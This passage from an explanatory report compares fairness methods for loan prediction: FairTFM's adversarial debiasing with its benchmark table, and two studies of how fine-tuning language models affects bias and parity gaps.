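where CE is cross-entropy, y is the label and s is the protected attribute. The second output acts as an adversary, like the one in LAFTR. A "gradient reversal layer" changes the sign of its gradient before it reaches the rest of the network, so the shared layers learn to hide s. LAFTR hides a single protected attribute, but FairTFM practises with a different one in each table, so a user can name the attribute in the examples and get a prediction without any retraining. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding it.

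The table gives averages from the main test, which covered 120 tasks from US census surveys, one for each combination of five prediction problems, three protected attributes and eight states. XGBoost is a standard method based on decision trees. FairPFN is an earlier tabular foundation model, pre-trained with the aim of making predictions that would stay the same if a person's group had been different.

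| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5 | 77.0% | 0.801 | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.098 |
| XGBoost | 74.4% | 0.760 | 0.116 | 0.144 | 0.097 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 0.733 | 0.107 | 0.134 | 0.094 |
| FairPFN | 69.0% | 0.695 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.069 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 0.754 | 0.077 | 0.098 | 0.065 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 0.731 | 0.059 | 0.072 | 0.025 |

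FairTFM with λ = 0.7 was about as accurate as logistic regression, and its gaps were more than a quarter smaller. It was four points less accurate than TabPFNv2.5, partly because its network is deliberately small. On ten tasks, it was nearly as accurate as a network of the same size with the same pre-training data, and had smaller gaps. The overall pattern was the same on 12 more tasks from six other data sets. FairTFM did not always beat ordinary models trained for a single task with a fairness constraint, especially when the protected attribute was age.

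FairTFM's representations contained less information about the group than the comparison network's. On an income task, a new classifier predicted the protected attribute from the comparison network's representations with an AUC of 0.746, where 0.5 is guessing. With FairTFM at λ = 25, the AUC was 0.542. The paper defines a fair representation as one that contains no information about the group among people with the same outcome. But the second output does not receive the outcome, so training also penalises group information that comes from a real difference in base rates. This objective, marginal invariance, can worsen error-rate gaps when base rates differ.

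All 132 tasks used random splits of the data, so the examples normally included both groups and both outcomes. If every labelled row came from the same group, as in the lender's sample, FairTFM could not learn from the examples which features distinguish the groups and should therefore be hidden.

### Fine-tuning language models

A lender could also fine-tune a language model on its data. Two recent studies seem to disagree about what this does to fairness.

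*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) tested parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. The researchers applied four such methods to seven- and eight-billion-parameter models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families, using ordinary conversations chosen to be harmless as training data. They then gave 235 of the resulting models questions designed to reveal stereotypes. In one, a boy and a girl stay behind after a maths class, and the model has to say who is bad at maths. Unless the text gives more detail, the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

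Fine-tuning made the models less fair overall. On questions whose text didn't contain enough information to answer them, a quarter of the fine-tuned models lost at least 13 percentage points of accuracy, and a quarter of the fine-tuned Llama models lost at least 30. When the text did contain the answer, accuracy also fell and bias increased. The fine-tuning method affected the results more than the number of passes through the data. IA³, which learns to scale some of the model's internal signals, caused no significant decline. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning, which learn extra inputs to place before the user's text, reduced accuracy on both kinds of question. Fine-tuning on programming exercises also made the models less fair.

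Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B on the full training sets of Adult, COMPAS and the credit-card data. They also tried first adjusting the data with three existing methods that weaken the links between the protected attribute and the other features or the outcome. Averaged over the adjusted versions, the parity gap was 42% smaller than with in-context learning, the gap in true positive rates was 54% smaller, and accuracy was 11% higher.

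The adjustments account for much of this improvement. Without them, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini had a larger parity gap than the in-context average in three of the six tests. For race on COMPAS, the gap was 0.432 after plain fine-tuning, 0.389 on average with in-context methods, and between 0.087 and 0.209 after fine-tuning on adjusted data. However, some of the smallest gaps occurred because the model gave nearly everyone the same answer. In the credit-card test for age, for example, one adjusted version of Qwen had a parity gap of 0.004 and an average recall of 0.505.

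Both sets of findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Taraghi and colleagues compared each model with itself before fine-tuning, to test whether training on unrelated text made it decline to guess less often. Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on one prediction task, and their fine-tuned models had learned from thousands of real outcomes in both groups. So a lender that fine-tuned a chatbot on its complete loan records might get fairer loan decisions from it but also more stereotyped answers to customers' questions.

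Neither study fine-tuned a language model on positive-only data, but the earlier argument about gradients still applies because a language model also learns by raising the probability of the answer in each training example. The lender's five files also lack the variety that helped in Li and colleagues' experiments. Keeping the files in the prompt is easier to undo than fine-tuning on them. The lender can compare each group's approval rate on unlabelled applicants with and without the examples, and then remove the examples.
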